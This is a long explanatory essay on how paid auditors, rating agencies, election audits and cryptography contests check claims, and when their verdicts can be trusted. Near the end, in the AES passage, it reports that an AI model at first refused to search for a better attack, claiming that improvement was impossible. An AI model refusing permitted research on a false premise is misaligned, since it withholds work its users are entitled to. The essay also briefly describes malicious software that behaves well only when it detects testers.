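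According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations between 2000 and 2007. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the rating agencies, said in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three largest had doubled their revenues from 2002 to 2007, to over $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex products. In April 2007 an analyst at one agency wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

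When house prices fell across the United States, the pools did fail together. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 slices of such products that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. The Commission found in its 2011 final report that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

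AAA mortgage securities without government backing lost much less than the number of downgrades suggests, however. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that these securities had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013, which is still more than buyers of the safest investments expected to lose. CDOs did far worse. Larry Cordell and colleagues estimated in 2011 that CDOs built mainly from mortgage securities would lose 65% of their original value, though this figure covers all their slices and not only the top ones.

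Some of this was honest error. The Commission blamed models that underestimated how far house prices could fall, and found that Moody's had no model designed for the particular risks of subprime loans until late 2006. Bad models would have misled the agencies even if investors had paid for the ratings. But the Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, also lists the agencies' drive for market share and pressure from investment banks among the causes.

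Other research supports the second explanation. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading rating agency often adjusted its model's result to make the AAA slice bigger. The adjustments were hard to justify on the likely grounds, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

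The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office to examine the rating agencies every year and required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each complex deal, but the final law only required a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea. As Insurance Journal (2011) reported, the law did little to change the practice of companies paying for their own ratings. In 2015, eight years after the downgrades began, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings.

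### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

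Andersen's Houston partners had much more to lose from offending Enron than the firm as a whole did. Enron was a huge client for their office but provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so concern for its reputation should have led the firm to stand up to Enron. Andersen's staff shredded documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury badly, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

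Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created a regulator to inspect audits and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit.

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts without reservation. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and Wirecard itself. EY said an elaborate fraud had deceived it. That may be true, and the case does not prove that EY looked away to keep a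 client. But the journalists and investors who had raised suspicions years earlier did not depend on Wirecard for fees, and some of the investors stood to profit if its shares fell.

Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients. Investors are still waiting for a decision on compensation. The country's highest civil court has ruled that their claims against EY do not belong in the model case meant to settle common questions for thousands of people at once (Schebitz, 2026, *Wirecard*). The ruling is procedural and does not settle whether EY owes investors anything. Their lawyers welcomed it and want to resume lawsuits that had been on hold (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026). The criminal trial of former Wirecard managers has lasted four years, and the verdict is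 due on 14 January 2027 (*WDH/Wirecard*, 2026).

### What audit inspectors find

Scandals show that audits can fail, but inspections give a better idea of how often they do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator created after Enron, reported serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate was 20%, down from 26%.

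A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor signed without enough evidence to support the opinion. Investors therefore have less reason to believe the accounts than they would assume from the signature, though the accounts may still be right. A deficiency doesn't show that the auditor was protecting a client, because a hurried or inexperienced team can leave the same gaps. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower. But they usually examine only parts of each audit, so they can miss problems in the rest.

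Britain's Financial Reporting Council grades audits instead. In its 2022–23 inspections of the seven largest firms, it graded 77% of audits as good or needing only limited improvements. This figure measures something different from the American ones, so comparing them cannot show which country has better auditors.

### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that paying checkers differently can make them more truthful comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed new certificates every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost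 around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors seem to have skipped at least some of the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 factories required to have such audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

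Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to do the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not at which factories. In the second year, their pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

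The researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors, and found that 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but not so low as to look suspicious. The new rules reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system had corrupted auditors capable of honest work, and that the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones.

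Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst readings. More honest checking therefore changed how the factories behaved, though critics of auditing such as Power might have feared it would improve only the paperwork.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, higher pay alone would not stop a factory from bribing an auditor, and back-checks alone would be a weak incentive for an auditor who still needed to please the factory to be rehired. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Measuring smoke from a chimney is easier to repeat than judging whether a company's debts are worth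 what it claims, or whether a filter bed will last ten years.

Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015. A council could do something similar by paying into a regional fund that picks engineers by lottery and has another engineer redo a fifth of their work.

### Security certificates and AI companies

Software companies that want large customers usually need a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines how they protect data. The software company pays for the report and has little to gain from a stricter examination than its customers demand. Delve, an American start-up, promised to use AI to get companies through this process in days.

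In March 2026 an anonymous former client using the name DeepDelver accused Delve of supplying fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) analyses 494 SOC 2 reports from a leaked spreadsheet, 493 of which contain the same oddly worded sentence. The 259 reports that covered a period of time had identical test results, and all stated that the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes of staff or responsibilities, and no departing customers. If each company had a 5% chance of a significant staff change in the period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be less than two in a million.

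Delve denies the accusations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients the leaked file linked to draft reports and that their real reports were valid. The company later said it does not act as an auditor and has "never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance (2026). It said independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory.

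The accusations remain unproven. Identical text in drafts shows that somebody used a template, which is normal for standard descriptions, and auditors could have corrected the results before signing. DeepDelver also says that some drafts contained test results before the client had described its systems, which would be harder to explain.

Whoever is right about the auditors, DeepDelver's account of being a client illustrates why a buyer who benefits from an easy pass is unlikely to report the seller. According to DeepDelver, Delve's price fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certificate and a security test included, when the client company threatened to go elsewhere. The client company later realised that it was giving its own customers false answers about its security, but it kept quiet because it wanted the sales. *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (August 2026),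 by the compliance firm RISCPoint, compares the whole market to Arthur Andersen, though RISCPoint works in this market and may gain from casting doubt on other firms' reports.

AI companies also need ordinary financial audits. Builder.ai, which sold software for making apps with AI, went bankrupt in June 2025. US investigators have since demanded a former executive's communications with the company's British auditor, according to Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025). The demand does not mean the auditor did anything wrong.

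Audits of AI systems are newer, and the party being checked often has even more control over the process. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias and to publish the results. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers can decide whether their tools fall under the law, so the lack of a published audit may mean that an employer had nothing to test, ignored the law or disliked what the auditor found.

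Refusing fees does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but developers have given it free access and computing credits. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see the next model still has a reason not to offend that developer. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not solve this unless the law also gave them a right of access.

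### Failures are easier to see than successes

Defenders of auditors and rating agencies can fairly complain that the public hears about Enron and Wirecard but not about the thousands of companies whose accounts were sound. When an auditor makes a company correct its profit figure before publication, nobody outside learns of the error.

Outsiders can rarely see what auditors correct, but China's government has collected companies' profits from before and after the audit. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found in 2016 that the auditors' changes improved the quality of the reported earnings, even though the companies were paying the auditors.

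Rating agencies also have a much better record with ordinary companies than with mortgage securities. Fewer than 1% of companies with S&P's top rating have defaulted within ten years, compared with more than a fifth of those it rated B, a grade well below investment quality. Issuers paid for both kinds of rating. But no single company provides much of an agency's income, and investors can check its ratings against decades of defaults. Mortgage securities came from a few powerful banks, and the newest kinds had never been through a fall in house prices. The water report is more like the mortgage ratings, because one council may provide much of an engineer's work and an error in the forecast would not show for years.

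But many failures are invisible too, which weakens the defence. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used Andersen's collapse to estimate how many. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and faced unusual scrutiny from investors and the press, which exposed old frauds. By comparing these companies with others, the three researchers estimated in 2023 that only about a third of corporate frauds come out in normal times.

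Gujarat's back-checks could show how good a paid checker was, because the engineers repeated randomly chosen readings whether or not anyone suspected a problem. Neither a list of scandals nor a long quiet period can show this. If another engineer redid a random fifth of the council's reviews and published the results, the resident could learn how often the council's engineer had been wrong without waiting for a filter bed to crack.

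## Election checks in which citizens can take part

In Gujarat, only other engineers could repeat the auditors' readings. Many American election officials also recheck a random sample, but their sample consists of marked paper ballots, so ordinary voters can watch the check and understand it.

All 50 states and Washington, D.C. audit their elections in some way, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. Many audits check only whether the voting machines worked or staff followed the correct procedures. A risk-limiting audit checks whether the reported winner really won. People examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and if it never is, they count every ballot by hand. *Auditing Elections* defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. An outcome is wrong in this sense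 if a full hand count of the paper ballots would show a different winner.

Texas began its first such audit in November 2026, after Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat by 12 percentage points. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that 16 states already used the method.

### A ballot-polling audit, step by step

The simplest kind is a ballot-polling audit, which works like an opinion poll of the ballots. Suppose the machines report that Smith beat Jones by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. Under BRAVO, a method that Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, the audit goes as follows:

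1. Officials list every box of ballots and the number of ballots in it.
2. Somebody rolls dice in public. A published computer program turns the numbers into a random list of ballots, such as the 212th ballot in box 40.
3. Staff fetch the first ballot on the list and read it in front of observers.
4. The audit starts with a score of 1. A vote for Smith multiplies the score by 1.1, which is twice Smith's reported share, and a vote for Jones multiplies it by 0.9, twice Jones's share.
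5. If the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, the audit ends and Smith's win stands. Otherwise staff go on to the next ballot. Officials can give up at any point and count everything by hand, and that count then replaces the reported result.

After 100 ballots, with 60 for Smith, the score is about 4.5, so the audit continues. After 600 ballots, with 330 for Smith, the score is just over 20.

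This limits the risk to 5% because the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, gains 10% whenever a ballot is for Smith and loses 10% whenever it is for Jones. If the race was really a tie, the bets are fair. A gambler making fair bets has at most one chance in 20 of ever turning $1 into $20, since with a better chance the bets would be profitable on average. If Smith really lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is smaller.

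The average number of ballots the audit needs, if the reported result is right, is roughly

2 ln(1/α) / m²

where α is the risk limit and m is the margin as a fraction of the votes. *DiffSum* (2015) gives this estimate for BRAVO. At a 5% risk limit it comes to about 600 ballots for a 10-point margin and 15,000 for a 2-point margin. A race like the one in Texas, with a 12-point margin and about ten million votes, would need only about 420. An unlucky sample can take much longer. According to *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020), giving BRAVO a 90% chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result after one round of sampling would have taken 181 ballots in Alabama, where the margin was 29 points, and about 96,600 in Florida, where it was 1.2.

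Other methods save work by comparing ballots with the machines' records of them. Georgia counts whole batches by hand and compares the totals, which meant counting more than 231,000 ballot cards in 2022. Stark (2023) estimates that a method called ONEAudit would have needed about 1,300 cards. But its statistics are harder to explain than the gambler's bets, so an audit that examines fewer ballots can leave voters taking more on trust.

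A risk limit of 5% means that the audit has at least a 95% chance of detecting a wrong outcome, whether it came from a bug, a mistake or fraud in the machine count. Even if 20% of reported outcomes were wrong, far more than anyone has reason to expect, an election that passed the audit would have at most a 1.2% chance of having the wrong winner. Few other checkers can state their detection rate in advance. Planted errors can be used to measure how many mistakes a referee has caught, but not to guarantee how many the referee will catch next time.

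### What a voter can watch

The dice roll is one of the Texas audit's main safeguards, although Radcliffe quotes the podcaster Joe Oltmann, who wrote that "A dice roll is not an audit" and wanted a hand count of the whole race. Nobody who tampered with the count could have known which ballots people would examine. Anyone can watch the 20 ten-sided dice land, enter the numbers into the published program and get the same list of ballots. They can then watch staff read the ballots and keep the score on a pocket calculator.

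Few voters could prove that risk-limiting audits work, but they can try one. At a meeting in Boston in 2018, Stark had participants audit an election in which playing cards stood for votes for Black or Red. Wisconsin Election Integrity's *An Illustrated Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* gives instructions for doing this at home. A voter who deals a few hundred rigged elections and sees the audit catch nearly all of them has their own evidence that it works.

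It is harder to check what happened to the paper ballots before the audit. If someone swapped ballots, or a box was missing from the list, the audit could confirm the wrong winner. Officials seal the boxes and record who handles them, and observers from rival parties can watch some of this, but voters can't guard a warehouse for two weeks. Griffiths (2026), in *Auditing the Audits*, also objects that the officials who run an election usually certify it too. Public dice rolls and rival observers partly answer this objection for the day of the audit, but less so for the days before it.

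Another critic of the Texas audit, the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan, wanted an investigation into whether the voters were citizens. A risk-limiting audit can't determine this, because it treats every ballot in the box as valid.

### When a machine marks the ballot

The audit also depends on the paper showing what voters chose. Voters who mark their ballots with a pen ensure this themselves. But many Americans choose candidates on a touchscreen, and a ballot-marking device prints the ballot. If someone has tampered with the device to print the wrong name, even a perfect audit will confirm the wrong votes. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, conclude that only voters who check their printouts could notice the error.

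For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters would notice errors on their ballots by holding a mock election in Michigan with machines that secretly changed a vote on each printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their ballots and 6.6% reported the error, according to the University of Michigan's *Voters fail mock election, exposing voting machine flaws* (2020). A sign above the scanner telling people to check did not help. Spoken reminders helped much more, especially when participants had a written list of the candidates they were supposed to vote for.

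Checking is also rare in real elections. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks at a working polling place. Half of the voters didn't inspect their printed ballots, and the rest looked at them for an average of 3.9 seconds, although there were 18 contests to check.

Voters can find such errors if they try. When *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022) required participants to compare their printouts with the list they had voted from, they made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests. An earlier experiment by Kortum and two colleagues also led to the conclusion that most voters can check but most don't.

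Even a low rate of checking can alert officials to a problem, though. If a machine altered 200 ballots and 6.6% of the affected voters reported it, officials would receive about 13 complaints, and the chance of receiving none would be about one in a million. But the complaints wouldn't prove that the machine was at fault. Voters choose in secret, so a poll worker can't tell whether the machine changed the vote or the voter touched the wrong name. Some people complain by mistake in every election, and officials can hardly cancel an election over 13 complaints they can't confirm.

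One remedy is for testers to vote on the machines in front of witnesses during the election and compare the printouts with what they entered. In *On the security of ballot marking devices*, Wallach (2019) argues that such audits can give officials confidence in the machines. Bernhard and colleagues reply that this testing can't rule out an attack. It works only if the machine can't distinguish testers from voters, and a malicious program might detect testers, for example because they vote faster than other people, and print accurate ballots until they leave.

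### Receipts, public lists and challenges

Cryptographers have designed voting systems that let voters check the result without relying on stored paper ballots. These systems are called end-to-end verifiable because voters can follow their votes from the screen to the final total. After a voter makes her choices, the machine encrypts them and prints a receipt with a code that identifies the encrypted ballot. The receipt doesn't reveal her vote, so she can't use it to prove to a vote buyer or a bully how she voted. After the election she can look for the code on a public list, and if it is missing, she can show her receipt as evidence.

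Anyone can also check the total, even though nobody decrypts a single ballot. In a common version of the method, a vote v is 1 for Smith and 0 for Jones, and the machine encrypts it as the pair

(gʳ, gᵛhʳ)

where g and h are public numbers and r is a random number that the machine picks afresh for each ballot. Multiplying numbers with the same base adds their exponents. So if officials multiply the first parts of all the pairs together, and then the second parts, they get an encrypted version of the sum of all the votes. They decrypt only that sum, and publish a proof that they did so correctly. Each ballot comes with a proof that v is 0 or 1, so nobody can cast a vote worth 100.

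This would be useless if the machine encrypted a vote for Jones when the voter had chosen Smith. She can't read the code, but once the machine has printed it, she can either cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the machine must reveal r, and anyone can then use software to work out which vote the code contains. The challenged ballot no longer counts, and she votes again. She can therefore make her choices on that ballot in front of witnesses, who can back up her complaint if the code contains a different vote.

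The machine has to commit to a ballot before the voter reveals whether they will challenge it. If 1% of voters challenge at random, the chance that none of 200 altered ballots is challenged is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. For 1,000 altered ballots it is 0.004%. This chance depends on the number of altered ballots, not the number of voters, so a few hundred challengers can protect a city's election. A company like Infura could limit false answers to customers it knew would never verify them, but a voting machine can't single out voters who won't challenge unless challengers behave differently in some way it can detect.

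Voters may not challenge machines even this often. Estonians who vote online can use a phone to check that the system received the right vote, and in most elections about 4% or 5% of them do. If those voters were a random 4%, there would be a 0.03% chance that 200 altered votes would all go unnoticed. But the Estonian check is simpler than a challenge. Claudia Acemyan and colleagues tested three end-to-end verifiable systems in 2014 and found that participants managed to cast only 58% of their ballots and to verify even fewer. Some thought they had voted when they had not.

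Voters also have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proofs. Rival parties can each write their own software, so voters need not all rely on the same experts, but they still have to rely on some experts. This would probably not satisfy the German constitutional court, which wanted voters to be able to check an election without special knowledge.

### The cryptographers' lost key

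In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for people who design end-to-end verifiable voting systems, used one called Helios to hold an election for seven posts. Three trustees each held part of the key that could decrypt the total, and Helios needed all three parts, so no two of them could secretly read the votes. Then one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, and nobody could find out who had won. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in an announcement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a mailing list under the title *When your security is too secure*.

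Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the association cancelled the election and decided to hold it again, this time with any two of the three parts of the key enough to decrypt the result. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their part, a system that needs all three parts will fail 5.9% of the time, while one that needs two will fail 0.1% of the time. But two dishonest trustees could now decrypt votes together.

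This failure misled no one, because the system produced no result instead of a false one, and every member could see that it had failed. But a country that could not learn who had won an election would be in serious trouble, which is one reason to keep paper ballots even if voters also get receipts.

### Whether audits make voters more confident

An audit can give voters good reason to accept a result and still not persuade them. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) asked 2,000 Americans about invented elections. Participants who read that an audit had confirmed the result were no more confident than those who read nothing about an audit. Also telling participants how far the audited count differed from the original made them slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, even when the difference was 1% of the vote, but no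 more confident that the election was accurate and secure.

How officials conducted the audit mattered more. When participants chose which of two counties had the more reliable result, publishing the audit's findings affected their choice most. They also preferred outside contractors to election officials. Democrats trusted contractors less than other participants did, perhaps because Republicans in Arizona and Wisconsin had hired outsiders to review the 2020 election.

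Participants also preferred audits of 10% of the votes to audits of 1%. This preference is reasonable if they know nothing else about an audit, but it is a poor guide to risk-limiting audits, whose strength hardly depends on the share of votes examined. In a race with ten million votes and a 10-point margin, checking 600 ballots, or 0.006% of the total, is usually enough. An audit that uses better statistical methods can examine fewer ballots, so it may look less impressive.

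Explaining the audit procedure seems to raise confidence in elections. In a 2024 study of more than 6,000 Americans, researchers showed some participants a graphic about one jurisdiction's audit. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports that these participants became more confident in that jurisdiction's elections, and that a step-by-step account of the process raised confidence more than the results did. Independents responded most. Confidence in elections elsewhere did not change, which is appropriate because an audit in one county is no evidence about the count in another. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, showed Florida voters either their own county's audit report or an interactive website with images of another county's ballots. They conclude that audit information can raise confidence and that the format matters.

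Gains in trust may not last. UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections* reports that videos about election security increased trust, but that the increase had disappeared a week later. Two-hour tours of election facilities in Maricopa County, Arizona, also increased trust, particularly among people who arrived sceptical. But sceptics who sign up for a tour may be more open to persuasion than other sceptics.

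Winning also has a large effect on confidence in elections. States United Democracy Center's *Survey* questioned the same 1,222 Americans shortly before and after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats did very well. The share of Democrats who were confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. The interviews ended on 16 November, before Texas began its audit, so the audit can't explain these changes.

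Georgia ran a record 20 audits after the same elections. People counted more than a million ballots by hand, and the results matched the machine count for 99.98% of the votes they checked, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). This is strong evidence that the machines counted the paper ballots correctly, and it is equally strong for Republicans and Democrats, whether or not it makes them more confident.

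### What the water report lacks

Voters can take part in these checks because anyone can read a ballot, whereas a resident who picked a random page of the water report could not judge it.

Random sampling also works better for elections than for the water report. To reverse a 10-point result, a cheat has to change about one ballot in 20, so a sample of a few hundred will include many changed ballots. But a single wrong corrosion rate could reverse the water report's conclusion. If the report uses 1,000 numbers and one is wrong, a random sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it.

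People also agree on how to settle a disputed election, by counting all the paper ballots. The equivalent for the water plant would be to wait ten years. Texas law requires its audit, so nobody has to volunteer, but no law requires a town to have an AI system's report checked.

The town could still use some of the method. Residents could roll dice to choose 100 pump readings from the report and compare them with photographs of the original logs, which would require no engineering knowledge. If the AI system had misread 5% of the readings, they would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one error. But this check would not catch a wrong conclusion drawn from correct readings.

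A version of the voter's challenge would come closer to testing the forecast itself. The council could give the system old records from 20 other plants, some of which later failed, without saying which plant it wanted to know about. The system would have to commit to a forecast for each, and the residents could then compare its forecasts with what had happened. They would have to rely on someone to choose the plants fairly and remove anything that identified them, because a system that recognised a plant might already have data on whether it failed.

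## Whether claims that survive open challenge hold up

Most specialist claims never get a final test like the full count that can end a disputed election. Their defenders point to how long the claims have gone unrefuted, which Mill thought was the best assurance people could have. But survival supports a claim only if able and motivated challengers would probably have refuted it had it been false.

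Suppose that 20% of claims of some kind are false and that nobody ever refutes a true one. If k challengers work separately, and each has a chance r of refuting a false claim, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

| Challengers | Chance that someone refutes a false claim | Chance that a surviving claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 3, each with a 5% chance | 14% | 17.7% |
| 20, each with a 10% chance | 88% | 2.9% |
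| The same 20, when half of false claims have flaws beyond their methods | 44% | 12.3% |
| 40 such challengers | 49% | 11.3% |

In the last two rows, half of the flaws can't be found by any method the challengers know. Adding 20 challengers therefore barely changes the chance of error. No number of challengers could bring it below 11.1% unless at least one had a new method.

### Public contests in cryptography

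Cryptographers usually can't prove that an encryption scheme will resist every attack, so they come to trust it after enough capable people have tried to break it and failed. They have kept unusually good records of these attempts, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses many of its encryption standards through public contests.

In December 2016 NIST asked for schemes that would resist quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) explains that each team had to describe the known attacks on its scheme and estimate how much computing those attacks would take. NIST publishes the specifications, takes comments from anyone, holds conferences and narrows the field after each round. In a later contest for digital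 signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, a NIST official publicly encouraged people to attack the candidates (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

Challengers have good reasons to try, because a successful attack earns a researcher recognition and can eliminate a rival to their own scheme. Ward Beullens, who broke a candidate called Rainbow in a weekend, is on the teams behind three of the schemes in NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

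Even so, many survivors of the early rounds failed later. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* found that about half of the 69 schemes in the first round of the 2016 contest had since turned out to be weaker than they were supposed to be. So had about a quarter of those still unbroken at the end of that round, after a year or so of attacks by specialists.

### SIKE

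SIKE was a method for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listened. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the idea behind it in 2011, and it survived three rounds of NIST's contest. In July 2022, NIST kept it for a fourth round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Catholic University of Leuven announced an attack that broke its weakest version in 62 minutes and its strongest in under a day.

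The attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before Jao and De Feo's proposal. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), Castryck and Decru needed only a day or two to work out the attack once they saw how the theorem applied. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this branch of cryptography, had also worked on the mathematical objects the attack used, but had not thought of combining them. In the terms of the table, SIKE's flaw was beyond the challengers' methods for 11 years, although the theorem behind the attack was already in print.

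Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who broke a small version of SIKE, but the prize had not led anyone to the flaw either. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that the new attack broke that version in less than five minutes. Decru had been trying to extend the method to another kind of cryptography, not to break anything, when he saw that his approach might work as an attack.

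### HAWK

In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and eight other candidates to a third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Expert reviewers had by then examined HAWK over two rounds and two years. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that roughly halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The one researcher working with it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

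HAWK hid a secret key inside a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry of the lattice could find the key far more easily. The AI model knew how to find such a symmetry, which the two researchers had not known how to do.

The attack reduced the work of breaking a small practice version from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program can break that version in about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The versions meant for real use are still far too hard to break. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and making the keys long enough to restore its strength would have removed that advantage. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July.

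NIST's defenders can fairly call both cases successes, because the contest exists to find weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme, and neither SIKE nor HAWK had become a standard. Researchers could break SIKE because its designers had published everything. But someone who trusted HAWK in June because experts had failed to break it would still have overestimated its strength, since those experts lacked the tools that became available that year.

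A careful observer could have seen warning signs. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close (Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026)). A human reached similar results later the same week, so people might well have broken HAWK soon without AI. A scheme that has survived several near misses deserves less confidence than one whose attackers have made no progress. Alagic and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about Classic McEliece, which is based on a 1978 design. No known attack comes close to threatening it, but they think recent progress weakens the argument that its long history guarantees its security.

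Outsiders can misread a failed attack, which shows only that one attack didn't work. On 25 June 2026, four researchers published what looked like a much more devastating attack on HAWK, though they said they had not tested its assumptions and did not claim to have broken the scheme. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes testing the attack with the help of two AI models. It took about two days to find that one of the assumptions was wrong. A layperson who learned on 5 July that the attack had failed might have felt reassured about HAWK, but a different attack succeeded 23 days later.

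Other survivors have held up well. NIST adopted the encryption standard AES in 2001, and few schemes have attracted more attacks. Anthropic's model also improved the best attack on a weakened version that uses seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, making it 200 to 800 times faster. The improved attack is still far from practical, even against the weakened version. A long record of survival can also discourage further challenges. At first the model refused to look for a better attack, on the grounds that improving on earlier work was impossible.

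A refutation of a claim about a cipher is also unusually easy to confirm. Anyone can run the HAWK program and see whether it forges a signature. The AES attack is too slow to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Confirming that a filter bed will crack in six years would take longer.

### Paying people to find mistakes

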